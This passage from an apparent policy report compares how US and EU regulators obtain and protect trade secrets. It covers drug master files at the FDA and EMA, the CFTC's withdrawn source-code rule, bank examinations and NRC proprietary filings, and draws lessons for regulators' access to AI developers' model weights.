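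The clearest difference was the effect of publication. Massachusetts did not deny that its ranked lists would probably expose the recipes, and the lists posed much the same threat to every brand, so Torruella could judge the lists together. Oregon's reports contained thousands of separate trade secret claims, some probably trivial, and Koh could not assume that publication would destroy every claimed secret. Publishing a model's weights would be closer to the Massachusetts case, because competitors would receive the whole asset at once.

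The courts also treated early lawsuits differently. The tobacco companies and PhRMA both sued before the state had published anything, but only the tobacco companies won an order against the entire reporting requirement. Koh's approach is close to Lipez's dissent, because Koh described whether any particular publication is a taking as a "fact-specific, individualized inquiry". That is a sensible way to treat varied information, but a company that waits until an official selects its secret for publication may have little time to reach a judge before the information is online.

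Earlier state law does not fully explain the opposite results. Oregon had expressly made trade secret protection depend on the public interest, and Bea considered that a fair warning. But the Massachusetts records law did not protect secrets that companies were legally required to submit, which was arguably a stronger warning, and the tobacco companies still won even though their industry was heavily regulated. The two decisions are therefore in some tension over what an owner may reasonably expect, and a company's prospects may depend on which court hears its case.

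### The petition to the Supreme Court

The Ninth Circuit refused to rehear *Stolfi* in October 2025, and in February 2026 PhRMA asked the U.S. Supreme Court to take the case. The Court's docket, *Pharmaceutical Research and Manufacturers of America v. O'Day* (2026), lists it as No. 25-1018, under the name of the department's current director. The petition raises two questions, according to SCOTUSblog's *Pharmaceutical Research and Manufacturers of America v. O’Day*: whether the Ninth Circuit used the right First Amendment test for reports to the government, and whether companies in highly regulated industries automatically lack reasonable expectations in their trade secrets.

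In March xAI filed a brief supporting PhRMA. Zac Morgan, a lawyer at the Washington Legal Foundation, which opposes Oregon's law, summarises xAI's argument in *Justices’ “CVSG” Signals Interest in Drug Companies’ Challenge to Oregon Compelled Speech* (Morgan, 2026). xAI argued that if the law is valid, government can force any company to reveal whatever officials think consumers might find interesting. That overstates the ruling, because Koh noted that consumer curiosity alone is generally not enough and relied on the particular imbalance of information in the drug market. But her reasoning does not make clear which other markets would qualify.

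Oregon initially chose not to respond, but the Court requested an answer, and the state filed one in May. On June 22, 2026, the justices asked the Solicitor General, who represents the federal government before the Court, whether they should hear the case. Morgan cites an estimate that the Court eventually accepts roughly 70 to 75 percent of cases in which it makes this request. Georgetown Law still listed the petition as pending in early September 2026. Unless the Supreme Court reverses the decision, *Stolfi* remains binding on federal trial courts in the western states, including California, where several of the largest AI developers are based.

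## Drug manufacturing files: secrets held by the FDA and the European Medicines Agency

Drug companies routinely give the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) full instructions for making their products, which reveal more than the ingredient lists that Massachusetts failed to make tobacco companies report. The companies rarely object, because the FDA has to keep the instructions secret. The European Medicines Agency (EMA), which evaluates medicines for the European Union, follows the same principle. Both agencies release clinical trial results more freely, and most of the lawsuits have been over those results.

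### The recipe in a US drug application

A company that wants to sell a new drug in the United States files a new drug application (NDA). The Code of Federal Regulations' *Content and format of an NDA* requires a section on chemistry, manufacturing and controls. The company must explain how it makes and purifies the active ingredient and how it controls the process. For the finished medicine, it must list every component it uses, whether or not that component ends up in the product, and name each manufacturer. It must also submit the master production record, which gives the instructions and describes the equipment for making a commercial batch, or an equally detailed account of how it makes a representative batch.

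The FDA can check the company's claims independently. On request, the company sends four samples of the drug and of its active ingredient, each large enough for the agency's laboratories to run every test in the application three times. Inspectors can also visit the factory, and refusing them entry is an offence under the U.S. Code.

The regulation requires enough detail for the agency to make "a knowledgeable judgment about whether to approve" the drug. A badly controlled process can leave impurities that harm patients, so the secret manufacturing details are closely connected to the hazard. The same kind of connection helped the government in *Monsanto*, and is one reason the requirement is so hard to challenge.

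### Drug master files

Many drug makers buy their active ingredient from a supplier that wants to keep its manufacturing process secret from them. The supplier can send the details directly to the FDA in a drug master file. According to FDA's *Drug Master Files (DMFs)*, such a file lets a drug maker rely on the supplier's information without seeing it. The file can cover an ingredient, a packaging material, a colouring or a flavouring.

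The supplier then gives the drug maker a letter of authorization, and the drug maker's application refers to the file by number. The FDA reads the file when it reviews that application, but does not approve or reject the file itself. The supplier must keep a list of everyone it has authorized and tell them when it changes the file, but it does not have to tell them its secrets. In *Letters of Authorization* (Johnson, 2026), an FDA supervisor explains that the agency cannot open a master file without such a letter, even when the supplier and the applicant are the same company.

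Johnson also uses invented companies to show how the system can go wrong. A supplier adds a second factory to its master file, and the FDA has never inspected it. The drug maker buys only from the first factory, but the supplier's letter of authorization covers the whole file, so the FDA declines to approve the drug. The supplier fixes the problem by writing a narrower letter. When the FDA finds a fault in the secret material, it gives the details to the supplier and tells the drug maker only that the file needs work.

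No law requires a supplier to submit a master file, but a supplier that refuses may have to show its process to the customer instead, or lose the sale. The system is popular. File numbers in FDA's *List of Drug Master Files (DMFs)* had reached 43,437 by the end of 2025, although the list includes inactive files.

Under the European version, the drug maker sees more of the supplier's file. The supplier divides the file into an open part, which the drug maker receives because it is responsible for the quality of its medicine, and a restricted part, which only the authorities see.

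AI companies often have the same relationship with each other as drug makers have with their suppliers. A firm that builds a medical product on another developer's model may need to satisfy a regulator about a model it cannot examine. A master file would let the regulator see the developer's evidence without disclosing it to the firm, but the regulator would still hold a copy of whatever the developer filed.

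### The rules against release

Section 331(j) of Title 21 of the U.S. Code prohibits anyone from revealing a trade secret "method or process" acquired through the FDA's powers, or using it for their own advantage. It makes exceptions for staff of the Department of Health and Human Services and for relevant court proceedings, and it does not allow the agency to withhold information from Congress. Section 331(j) covers fewer kinds of information than the Trade Secrets Act, but it is stricter because it has no general exception for disclosures authorised by law. The FDA would therefore find it very hard to justify publishing a manufacturing process under its own regulations, and Congress would probably have to change the statute.

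The FDA's regulations protect a drug's manufacturing details more strongly than the evidence that it works. Before approval, the agency will not confirm that an application exists unless that is already public. After approval, under the Code of Federal Regulations (2018), it releases summaries of the safety and effectiveness data, along with adverse reaction reports that do not identify patients. Manufacturing methods, quality-control procedures and quantitative formulas stay secret unless they have already become public, or the company has abandoned the product and they no longer count as confidential.

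The FDA releases the full safety and effectiveness data on request once a specified event occurs, unless the company shows extraordinary circumstances. These events include the end of work on an application, the withdrawal of an approval, and the date when the FDA approves, or could approve, the first generic copy. By then the data have usually lost much of their commercial value. A recipe may keep its value for much longer, and the rule for recipes sets no similar date for release.

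Under the Code of Federal Regulations, a company can mark records it considers secret as confidential when it submits them to the FDA or soon afterwards, and the marking lasts ten years. If someone requests marked records and the FDA thinks it may have to release them, the agency must try to notify the company, which has ten working days to object. If the FDA rejects the objection, the company has five more working days to sue. If it does, the FDA withholds the records until all appeals are over.

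That delay lets drug companies keep their information secret while courts decide the dispute, which the Supreme Court refused to let Monsanto do. But if a requester sues the FDA for withholding records, the agency requires the company to join the case and defend the secrecy of its information. A company that doesn't join risks losing the protection.

### Public Citizen v. FDA

The FDA used to define trade secrets much more broadly. In 1979 the Health Research Group of the consumer organisation Public Citizen asked for records on artificial lenses that surgeons implant after removing cataracts. The FDA was still studying the lenses and had several thousand reports of adverse reactions. It withheld the records as trade secrets, which it then defined as any information used in a business that gave an advantage over competitors.

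The federal appeals court in Washington rejected that definition in *Public Citizen Health Research Group v. Food and Drug Administration* (Edwards, 1983). It held that a trade secret under Exemption 4 must be a secret, commercially valuable plan, formula, process or device that is used to make a product and results from innovation or substantial effort. The information must relate directly to production, and reports of harm to patients clearly did not.

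Edwards pointed out that the FDA's definition left nothing for Exemption 4's other category, confidential commercial information. When the judges asked the government's lawyer to name something that belonged only in that category, the lawyer could not give an example. Edwards also drew on an article by the law professors Thomas McGarity and Sidney Shapiro, who had argued that the broad definition came from disputes over disloyal employees and broken contracts and was a poor guide to what the public should know about health risks.

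The Health Research Group won on the definition of a trade secret but did not get most of the records. Edwards agreed with the trial judge that nearly all of them contained confidential commercial information, because competitors could have used the test results without paying for the research. He sent seven documents back for reconsideration. He also ruled that only harm from competitors using the information counts, not embarrassment or unhappy customers.

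The FDA has since adopted the narrow definition almost word for word, and the U.S. Department of Justice notes that the same appeals court repeated it in 2001. The definition applies only to Exemption 4, so it does not decide what counts as a trade secret under state law or the Takings Clause. Training code would easily fit the definition as a process for making a product. Model weights fit less naturally because they are part of the product, although a developer could call them the formula that produces the answers it sells. Even if weights did not meet the definition, Exemption 4 would cover them as confidential commercial information.

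### Vanda and the secrets an agency passes on

An agency can reveal one company's information through the instructions it gives to others, without releasing any document. Vanda Pharmaceuticals accused the FDA of doing this with Fanapt, a schizophrenia drug, and Hetlioz, a treatment for a sleep disorder. According to the law firm Crowell & Moring's account of the case, *Does Government Disclosure of a Company’s Trade Secrets Amount to an Unlawful*, the FDA had proposed limits on the drugs' dissolution rate, particle size and impurities. Vanda accepted the limits to get approval, and the FDA later required makers of generic copies to meet the same ones.

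Vanda Pharmaceuticals sued for compensation in 2023, stating in its complaint that it had supplied its manufacturing details because the FDA promised strict confidentiality. The U.S. Court of Federal Claims (2024) described the case as the first of its kind and let the takings claim proceed, though it doubted the claim would succeed. The Congressional Research Service warned that the dispute could affect the availability and price of medicines.

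Vanda lost its takings claim in January 2025. The judge held that the dissolution limits were not Vanda's property (Lidgett, 2025, *Vanda Loses Takings Clause Arguments In Trade Secret Fight*) because Vanda had not developed them itself (BioSpace, *Vanda Loses Confidentiality Complaint Over FDA's Talks With Generics Developers*). A company whose own process the FDA had disclosed to a rival would have a better case, because the agency's confidentiality rules look much like the explicit guarantee that protected some of Monsanto's data.

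AI regulators could easily run into the same problem. An agency that learned of an effective safeguard at one developer might want to require it of the others. After *Vanda*, the first developer would have to show that it had invented the safeguard and that the requirement revealed more than a goal to meet.

### Clinical data at the EMA

The EMA also keeps manufacturing details confidential, but it has gone further than the FDA in publishing clinical data. When two Danish researchers asked for trial reports on anti-obesity drugs in 2007, the agency refused in order to protect the companies' commercial interests. It began to release such reports on request after the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints against EU bodies, criticised the refusal in 2010.

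In 2014 the EMA adopted a policy of publishing clinical reports online after it finishes reviewing a medicine, without waiting for requests. Companies may propose deletions, but they must justify each one. Readers must agree not to use the reports to seek approval for their own products. The first reports appeared in 2016. The agency suspended most publication in 2018, when Brexit forced it to move from London to Amsterdam, and resumed in 2023.

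Two companies challenged the release of reports under the older system of individual requests. In 2015 another drug company asked for the clinical study report on Translarna, PTC Therapeutics' treatment for a muscle-wasting disease. MSD Animal Health faced a similar request for toxicology reports on Bravecto, which kills fleas and ticks on dogs. In both cases the EMA decided to release reports with some passages removed, but the companies wanted them kept entirely secret. They argued that the law should presume such reports confidential, because a rival could use them as a guide to its own application or submit them to a regulator outside the EU.

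An EU judge suspended the releases while the cases continued, and in 2018 the EU's General Court rejected both challenges. On appeal, Advocate General Gerard Hogan, an adviser to the Court of Justice, sided with the companies. The Court disagreed with him in January 2020, holding that the EMA may use a general presumption of confidentiality in some circumstances but never has to. A company that wants to keep a passage secret must identify it and explain how its release would cause harm that is reasonably foreseeable and not just hypothetical.

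Five years later, the Ninth Circuit took a similar view of Oregon's drug-price reports, declining to assume that every publication would cause serious harm. The rule suits long reports in which some passages matter far more than others, and a developer would have little difficulty meeting it for model weights.

Article 39(3) of the TRIPS agreement, the World Trade Organization's treaty on intellectual property, sets a minimum standard for protecting unpublished test data that governments require before they approve medicines or farm chemicals containing new chemical entities. Governments must protect the data against "unfair commercial use" if producing it took considerable effort. They must also keep it secret, unless disclosure is necessary to protect the public or they take steps to prevent unfair commercial use. Countries disagree about what counts as unfair. The United States and the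 EU give the original company a period in which rivals cannot rely on its data, while others, including India, think the treaty requires less. The article does not mention software, so it offers AI developers no direct protection.

### Whether the FDA should publish more

Critics of the FDA's secrecy mostly want clinical data, not manufacturing details. Lurie and Zieve (2006), who worked for Public Citizen, reviewed six disputes over requests for FDA records, including data on abandoned drugs and on uses the agency had rejected. Lurie later joined the FDA, and a study he and his colleagues published in the *BMJ* in 2015 supports the case for more openness. It compared 61 confidential letters in which the FDA had declined to approve a drug with what the companies told the public. In 18 percent of cases the company issued no press release, and in another 21 percent the release mentioned none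 of the FDA's reasons. Seven of the letters reported higher death rates among treated patients, and only one press release mentioned this.

In a 2021 article in the *California Law Review*, Christopher Morten and Amy Kapczynski argued that the FDA already has the legal authority to share much more clinical data. They proposed giving it to independent researchers under agreements that forbid commercial use. This would let outsiders check the agency's decisions without helping a company's rivals.

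The industry's main reply is that competitors would benefit from expensive research without paying for it, an argument that persuaded the judges in *Public Citizen*. Companies add that trial reports reveal their research strategy, and that promises not to misuse data are hard to enforce abroad. In 2013 the US and European trade associations offered instead to have companies share data with qualified researchers who apply for it. That has made more data available, but each company still decides whether researchers get the data they need to check its drug. The free-riding argument is also weaker than it was in 1983, because US law now protects a drug with a new active ingredient from most generic applications for five years.

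The FDA has done some of what its critics wanted. In July 2025 it published more than 200 letters of the kind Lurie had studied, after removing trade secrets, and it later promised to release new ones soon after sending them.

### The 2020 breach at the EMA

Confidentiality rules protect a secret only while the agency's computers are secure. On December 9, 2020, the EMA announced that it had suffered a cyberattack. Pfizer and BioNTech disclosed the same day that the intruders had accessed documents from the application for their COVID-19 vaccine, which the agency was then reviewing. The two companies said their own systems had not been breached. Moderna soon reported that the attackers had seen some of its documents too.

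The EMA found that the attackers had reached only one computer application and had mainly looked for material on COVID-19 medicines and vaccines. It published little about how they got in. The Dutch newspaper *de Volkskrant*, citing people close to the investigation, reported in March 2021 that Russian and Chinese spies had each hacked the agency in 2020, and that the Russians had exploited weaknesses in its two-step login.

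Some of the documents, including internal emails about the review, appeared online in January 2021. The EMA warned that the thieves had altered some of the correspondence before posting it, in ways that could undermine trust in vaccines. If the owner of a stolen secret denies the altered parts, that may confirm that the rest is real.

The journalist Serena Tinari described the leaked files in the *BMJ* in March 2021. They showed that EMA staff had worried the previous November about vaccine batches from the planned commercial process. About 55 percent of the RNA in those batches was intact, compared with about 78 percent in the batches used in trials. In newer batches, the figure was back up to about 70 to 75 percent. When the *BMJ* asked what level the EMA had accepted, the agency said this was confidential. The leak exposed manufacturing details that regulators almost never publish, some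 of which were of interest to the public.

The commercial damage seems to have been small. The attack did not delay the review, the EU approved the vaccine on December 21, and there is no public evidence that a competitor used the documents. Stolen model weights would lack the protection the vaccine had, since anyone who wanted to copy the vaccine would still have needed specialised factories, scarce raw materials and a regulator's approval.

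## Trading algorithms and bank models: the fight over source code in finance

Drug companies give the FDA their manufacturing instructions because they cannot sell a medicine without its approval. In the United States, a firm that trades by computer does not need approval for its algorithms. When a financial regulator sought easy access to the algorithms' source code, the firms resisted for almost five years and won. Banks have resisted far less, although their supervisors can examine almost everything they do.

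### The 2015 proposal

The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) oversees US exchanges for futures, which are contracts to buy or sell something later at a price fixed now. By 2014, more than 95 percent of trading on these exchanges was electronic, and automated systems were on at least one side of almost 80 percent of the volume in some markets. A faulty or manipulative program can do great damage before anyone intervenes. In the "flash crash" of May 6, 2010, US markets lost more than $1 trillion in less than an hour. They soon recovered most of the loss, but regulators took nearly half a year to explain it.

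The CFTC's *Regulation Automated Trading* (2015), or Regulation AT, proposed new risk controls for automated trading. It would have required each firm to maintain a "source code repository" with copies of all the code it used in live trading and a record of who had changed it, when and why. The repository would have been subject to the same rule as ordinary business records, which are "open to inspection by any representative" of the CFTC or the Justice Department, according to the National Law Review's *CFTC Issues Sweeping Proposed Rulemaking Regarding Automated Trading*. Officials could therefore have demanded a firm's algorithms without a subpoena.

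At the meeting that launched the proposal, Commissioner J. Christopher Giancarlo asked whether code was equivalent to records of past activity. The head of the agency's market oversight division invited public comment on how far the records rule extended, according to DSG (2015). Giancarlo also said he knew of no other industry in which the federal government had "such easy access to a firm's intellectual property", as DTN's *CFTC Proposes Automated Trading Rule* (2015) reported, but the drug industry was a counterexample.

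### Why trading firms objected

A rival who obtained a trading firm's code could copy its strategy, or predict its orders and trade ahead of them, and either would quickly erase the firm's profit. The CFTC received 54 comment letters on the proposal and 19 more after a public round table in June 2016. Many warned that hackers could steal code from government computers. Some of the alarm came from the mistaken belief that the agency planned to collect every firm's code in one place. Each firm would have kept its own repository and made its contents available only when officials asked.

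Another worry was that an official who had studied a firm's code might later work for a competitor. The CFTC answered that it trained its staff on confidentiality every year and reminded them of their duties before they left. Its regulations also prohibit former employees from disclosing confidential information, which matters because the Trade Secrets Act, by its wording, covers a person who discloses a secret while "being an officer or employee" of the government. Even so, a former official could remember an idea from the code and use it at a new firm, and this would be hard to detect.

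Several firms doubted that officials would learn much from code alone. Traders at the round table said that when a system malfunctions, they first check its log files, which record what the system did and what data it received. An earlier accident supports their view. In August 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $460 million after a technician failed to copy new code to one of its eight servers. An inspector who read the new code could easily have missed the fault, which was in old code still running on the eighth server.

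The advocacy group Better Markets supported the proposal, arguing that regulators could not reconstruct a manipulative algorithm from market data alone. Even the Managed Funds Association, which represents hedge funds, accepted that firms should preserve their code and a history of changes in case of an investigation. The serious disagreement was over how officials would get access to the code.

### The subpoena dispute

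In November 2016 the CFTC voted 2–1 for a revised proposal, *Regulation Automated Trading* (2016). It exempted source code from the ordinary records rule. Officials could obtain code only through a subpoena or a "special call", a demand for information used in market oversight, and the commissioners would have to vote to approve either one. Firms would have to keep their code, its change history and any log files for five years. The definition of code included a trading system's settings and any logic built into its chips. The revision reduced the number of firms covered from an estimated 420 to about 120.

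Giancarlo still voted no. In his *Statement of Dissent by Commissioner J. Christopher Giancarlo* (2016), he accepted that the CFTC could already get code by subpoena and objected only to the special call, because it lacked the protections that a subpoena gives code owners. The recipient of a subpoena can challenge its scope and timing or claim a legal privilege, and if the recipient refuses to comply, the agency must ask a federal court to enforce it. Giancarlo added that a special call would be no faster, since both routes required a vote, and that oversight staff could pass the code to the agency's enforcement lawyers, who would then not need a subpoena.

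The CFTC replied that subpoenas are mainly for investigating suspected violations, while its oversight staff might need to read code after an unusual market event in which nobody had broken the law. It also argued that inspecting business records had always been central to its work. Chairman Timothy Massad said the special call gave the agency the same tools it already had for traders who did not use algorithms, according to Mondaq's *CFTC Approves Supplemental Proposal for Proposed Regulation AT*.

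Massad's comparison is fair only up to a point. A human trader's records mostly show what the trader has already done, and much of the strategy stays in the trader's head. An algorithm's code reveals how the firm will trade in the future. But if officials could never read the code, a firm could avoid ordinary inspection of its trading decisions simply by automating them.

A subpoena gives the owner of source code limited protection, because courts generally enforce one if the inquiry is within the agency's authority, the demand is reasonably specific and the information is relevant. In practice the owner mostly gains time and some leverage to negotiate conditions, such as having officials read the code on its premises. The chance to seek review before complying does have constitutional weight. In *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the Supreme Court struck down a law that let police inspect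 hotel guest registers on demand, because hotels could not seek review before facing a penalty. The Court said an administrative subpoena would be one way to provide that review. It recognised an exception for a few closely regulated industries, such as mining and firearms dealing. The CFTC would probably have argued that futures trading was another, but the question never reached a court.

A takings claim would have been weaker than Monsanto's, because the CFTC proposed to keep the code confidential.

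Security was the weakest part of the agency's case. The explanation published with the revised rule mentioned reading code at the firm or on computers without a network connection, but the rule itself required neither. Giancarlo wanted the rule to include commitments like these and a promise to return the code. He cited breaches at the Federal Reserve and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), and a bank regulator's former employee who had copied thousands of files onto thumb drives before retiring and could not find the drives. He also warned that foreign governments would copy the rule just as the United States was opposing Chinese demands for American source code. Some trade agreements now restrict such demands.

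The revision would also have made firms that used outside software responsible for producing their suppliers' code, which the suppliers had already said they would not release.

### The withdrawal and the principles that replaced the rule

In June 2020 the CFTC voted 3–2 to withdraw both versions of its proposed Regulation AT. The CFTC's *Regulation Automated Trading; Withdrawal* (2020) specifically rejected compelling firms to produce source code without a subpoena. Chairman Heath Tarbert called the source code provision the most problematic part of the plan. He also criticised its fixed list of risk controls, which would have locked in the technology of 2015, and its requirement that trading firms register even if they held no customers' money.

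On the same day the commissioners voted 4–1 to propose a replacement, as the FIA's *CFTC withdraws Reg AT, advances supplemental electronic trading proposal* (2020) reported. The final rule, the CFTC's *Electronic Trading Risk Principles* (2021), places its duties on the exchanges and contains three principles:

- Exchanges must have rules to prevent, detect and limit disruptions caused by electronic trading.
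- They must apply risk controls to every electronic order before it can trade.
- They must promptly notify the CFTC of any significant disruption.

Under this approach, the agency learns of failures and judges whether the exchange's precautions were reasonable, without needing to see a trader's code. An exchange can cut off a program that floods it with orders, whatever the reason. The approach works less well against deliberate manipulation, where the programmer's intent matters, but the CFTC still has its subpoena power for those cases.

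The withdrawal was a policy decision, so a later group of commissioners could propose the special call again unless Congress prohibited it.

### The EDGAR breach and the bills in Congress

In January 2017 Representative Sean Duffy, a Wisconsin Republican, proposed barring the CFTC from compelling anyone to produce trading code or "similar intellectual property" without a subpoena (U.S. House of Representatives, *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 115-2*, 2017). He attached the proposal to the Commodity End-User Relief Act, which the House passed by 239 votes to 182 (FIA, 2017). The bill then died in a Senate committee (LegiScan, *Commodity End-User Relief Act*, 2017).

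Duffy's next bill concerned the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the stock market, and a security failure there helped his case. In September 2017 the SEC disclosed that hackers had broken into EDGAR, its system for company filings, the year before. They had exploited a flaw in the part of EDGAR for practice filings, some of which contained financial results that companies had not yet announced. In January 2019 the SEC accused a Ukrainian hacker and a group of traders of using stolen results to trade ahead of at least 157 earnings announcements, for a profit of at least $4.1 million.

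About two weeks after the SEC's disclosure, Duffy introduced the Protection of Source Code Act, a bill to bar the SEC from compelling production of source code without a subpoena. Members of both parties sponsored it, and a House committee approved it 46–14 (LegiScan, *Protection of Source Code Act*, 2017). The House passed it 271–145 in February 2018 as part of a larger package (Yang, *House Votes to Require SEC Subpoena for Traders' Source Code*, 2018).

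In the debate, printed in the Congressional Record's *TRID Improvement Act of 2017* (2018), Duffy cited the hack of the SEC and argued that a store of many firms' code would be "one-stop shopping for hackers". He did not object to officials reading code at a firm's offices, but wanted them to need a subpoena to take a copy away. Maxine Waters, the committee's senior Democrat, replied that the bill would slow the SEC's response to the next crash. Americans for Financial Reform, a coalition of advocacy groups, argued that officials would need an enforcement case before they could issue a subpoena, so they would have to wait until the damage was done. Like Massad, Public Citizen argued that officials could already inspect the instructions and records of human traders.

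Duffy and his critics disagreed about what the bill would prohibit. It barred the SEC from compelling a person to "produce or furnish" code. Those words seem to describe handing over a copy, which supports Duffy's interpretation, but the bill did not expressly preserve the right to read code on site. If the bill banned only taking copies without a subpoena, it would still have allowed routine examinations.

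The EDGAR breach was good evidence that the SEC could lose control of valuable information, but weaker evidence for a subpoena requirement. Hackers could steal a subpoenaed copy as easily as any other, though the agency might hold fewer copies if it needed subpoenas to get them. The EDGAR hackers also took information that companies would soon have published, while a trading firm may rely on its code for years. The best protection against a similar breach is to leave the code with its owner, as Duffy's remarks about on-site reading implied.

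The package never became law. Senator David Perdue introduced a Senate version of the source code provision in December 2018, but that Congress ended weeks later without enacting it.

In March 2026 Representatives David Rouzer, a Republican, and David Scott, a Democrat, introduced the CFTC Proprietary Information Act, which deals with security directly. It would require the CFTC to define when it may demand proprietary information, limit which employees can see it and plan how to share it safely with other agencies, according to the Office of David Rouzer's *Rouzer Introduces Bill to Protect Investors' Data* (2026). The announcement does not mention a subpoena requirement. The bill's sponsors say the agency still lacks clear procedures for protecting such information, the same complaint Giancarlo made ten years earlier.

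### How bank examiners get access

Bank supervisors already have most of the access that the CFTC wanted. Federal law requires a full on-site examination of most insured banks every 12 months, or every 18 months for some smaller, sound ones. Examiners may look into all of a bank's affairs, including its software, without a subpoena. The largest banks have teams of examiners assigned to them all year, and these teams have traditionally worked on site. Anthropic has compared some of the outside evaluators of its AI models to these resident examiners.

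Supervisors treat what they learn as confidential supervisory information, which includes examination reports, ratings and other material that an agency creates or obtains while supervising a bank. The Freedom of Information Act has a separate exemption for this information, Exemption 8, so an agency can refuse a request without showing that the material contains a trade secret. The restrictions also bind the bank, which generally may not show its examination report to outsiders without the agency's permission. The bank can still use documents that it produced for its own business and keeps in its own files, so an examination does not restrict what it can do with its own code.

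In 2006, Congress removed another reason for banks to withhold material from their supervisors. Under the rule most federal appeals courts follow, a company that voluntarily gives a government agency its lawyers' confidential advice loses the attorney-client privilege for that advice, so its opponents in a lawsuit can demand it too. The 2006 law lets a bank share privileged material with a banking supervisor and keep the privilege against everyone else. If the bank's lawyers have written a memo on whether a lending model discriminates, the bank can show it to the examiner without having to give it to customers who sue. Memos about a model's legal problems are often privileged, although ordinary source code is not.

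### What supervisors ask about a bank's models

Banks use statistical models to set loan terms, detect money laundering and estimate losses. In 2011 the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued guidance on managing the risk that such models are wrong or misused. The FDIC adopted it in 2017. On April 17, 2026, the three agencies replaced it with a shorter, looser version, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026).

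The new guidance describes good practice, but supervisors will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it, though they can still act against unsafe practices. It is aimed mainly at banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It encourages banks to keep an inventory of their models, document them, compare their predictions with actual outcomes, and have independent experts challenge the models' assumptions. These experts can be the bank's own staff if they have enough independence and authority to force changes. An examiner can review the results of this work and will often not need a copy of the code.

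A bank that buys a model may not receive its code, because the vendor can keep it secret. The guidance still recommends that the bank learn how the model was designed and monitor its results. Without the code, the bank has to use the model's behaviour and what the vendor will explain to judge whether the model works.

The agencies excluded generative AI and AI agents from the guidance because they considered them "novel and rapidly evolving". The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) promised a request for public comment on banks' use of AI. Until the agencies issue further guidance, banks must rely on their general risk controls for these models, which are the hardest to check by reading code.

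### Why banks accept what trading firms resisted

In return for supervision, the government insures banks' deposits and the Federal Reserve can lend to them in a crisis. A bank that shut out its examiners could lose its insurance or its charter. Many of the trading firms that Regulation AT would have covered traded only with their own money and had no comparable support. The Supreme Court drew a similar line in *Horne*, where it treated a pesticide licence as a government benefit but not the sale of raisins.

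A bank also has less to lose from a leaked model than a trading firm has from leaked code. A competitor that stole a bank's credit model would still need deposits, capital, borrowers and a banking licence to profit from it, and the model might fit the competitor's customers badly. A thief can start making money from stolen trading code as soon as it is connected to an exchange. AI model weights are closer to trading code in this respect.

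Banks are also used to federal examination. Examiners have visited national banks since the 1860s, and each bank deals with the same agency year after year, so both sides have reason to keep the relationship workable. The CFTC was asking firms, some of which it had never registered, to trust it with their source code, their most valuable asset, before any such relationship existed.

Banks do not trust supervisors completely, and supervisors have sometimes given them reason not to. In 2014 a former Federal Reserve Bank of New York examiner who had joined Goldman Sachs obtained confidential supervisory documents from a former colleague still at the New York Fed. Both men pleaded guilty to a crime, and Goldman paid regulators more than $86 million. Trading firms feared that something very similar would happen to their code.

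In April 2025 the OCC told Congress that hackers had broken into its email and reached sensitive information about the condition of the banks it supervises. Bloomberg reported that the intruders had been able to read about 150,000 messages since 2023, and that JPMorgan Chase and Bank of New York Mellon had reduced the information they sent the agency electronically, though both still had to give its examiners access.

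## Reactor designs: proprietary information at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses and inspects civilian nuclear plants, sees companies' most valuable technical secrets. Unlike bank supervisors, who work mostly in private, it has to explain its licensing decisions to the public and sometimes defend them against a plant's opponents. Its rules therefore let it publish a trade secret when the public's interest in understanding a decision outweighs the commercial harm.

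### The affidavit and the paired reports

A reactor vendor's secrets include its fuel designs, its test data and the methods it uses to predict how a reactor will behave in an accident. The vendor often sends such a method to the NRC once, in a "topical report". After the NRC approves the report, power companies that buy from the vendor can cite it in their applications. This resembles the FDA's system of drug master files, except that the FDA never approves the file itself.

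A company that wants the NRC to keep part of a submission secret must follow section 2.390 of the agency's regulations, *Public inspections, exemptions, requests for withholding* (eCFR). It must mark every page that contains secret material and give the reason beside it. It must also file an affidavit that identifies the secret passages, gives the legal basis for withholding them and describes the specific harm their release would cause. An officer or senior manager whom the company has chosen to review the material must sign the affidavit. If a power company submits a vendor's analysis, the vendor must sign, because the affidavit must come from the owner of the secret. The NRC has no duty to check unmarked documents for secrets and may publish them.

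Westinghouse, a major American reactor vendor, has used this procedure for decades. In one affidavit, Wiesemann, a licensing manager in its reactor division, swore that the company had specifically delegated the review of proprietary information to him. A company can also reuse an affidavit. In June 1980 Westinghouse sent the NRC an analysis of the forces on a reactor when a pipe breaks and coolant escapes. Westinghouse's *Application for Withholding Proprietary Information from Public Disclosure* (1980) relied on affidavits from 1977 and 1978 because the new material was of the same technical type.

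That application covered two report numbers under a single title. Vendors usually write a proprietary version of a report for the NRC and a second version for the public. Westinghouse's public versions keep the brackets around each secret passage but omit the text between them, and small letters beside the brackets refer to reasons listed in the affidavit. Readers can therefore see where the vendor removed text and what reason it gave, but they cannot judge whether the reason is a good one.

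The NRC decides on the request in two steps. It first determines whether the information is a trade secret or confidential, considering whether the owner has kept it private, whether owners customarily do so for a good reason, whether the agency received it in confidence, and whether it is publicly available. If the information qualifies, the NRC weighs the owner's competitive position against the public's right to be "fully apprised as to the bases for and effects of the proposed action". If it decides to publish, it must explain why and set a publication date, which gives the owner a chance to go to court first.

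### Westinghouse v. NRC

Westinghouse challenged this balancing test soon after the NRC adopted it in its modern form in 1976. The Third Circuit, the federal appeals court for Pennsylvania and neighbouring states, rejected all six of the company's arguments in *Westinghouse Electric Corporation v. United States Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (1977).

Westinghouse's best argument came from the Atomic Energy Act of 1954. The Act requires licensees to give the agency technical information, but lets the agency use it only for defence and security and to protect public health and safety. Congress added that limit deliberately. The 1946 Act had aimed to spread nuclear technology to as many licensees as possible, and industry wanted that policy reversed. W. Sterling Cole, chairman of the congressional committee on atomic energy, said that the new language would stop officials from passing a developer's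 ideas to outsiders.

Gibbons accepted that Congress disfavoured disclosure but did not think it had prohibited disclosure completely. The Act lets the public take part in licensing and lets courts review the results, so publishing the basis of a decision could itself protect health and safety. In his interpretation, a licence applicant agrees that the NRC may disclose its secrets to the extent that they bear on safety or defence. The ruling therefore gives the NRC no clear power to publish a vendor's manufacturing costs, for example, just because people are curious about them.

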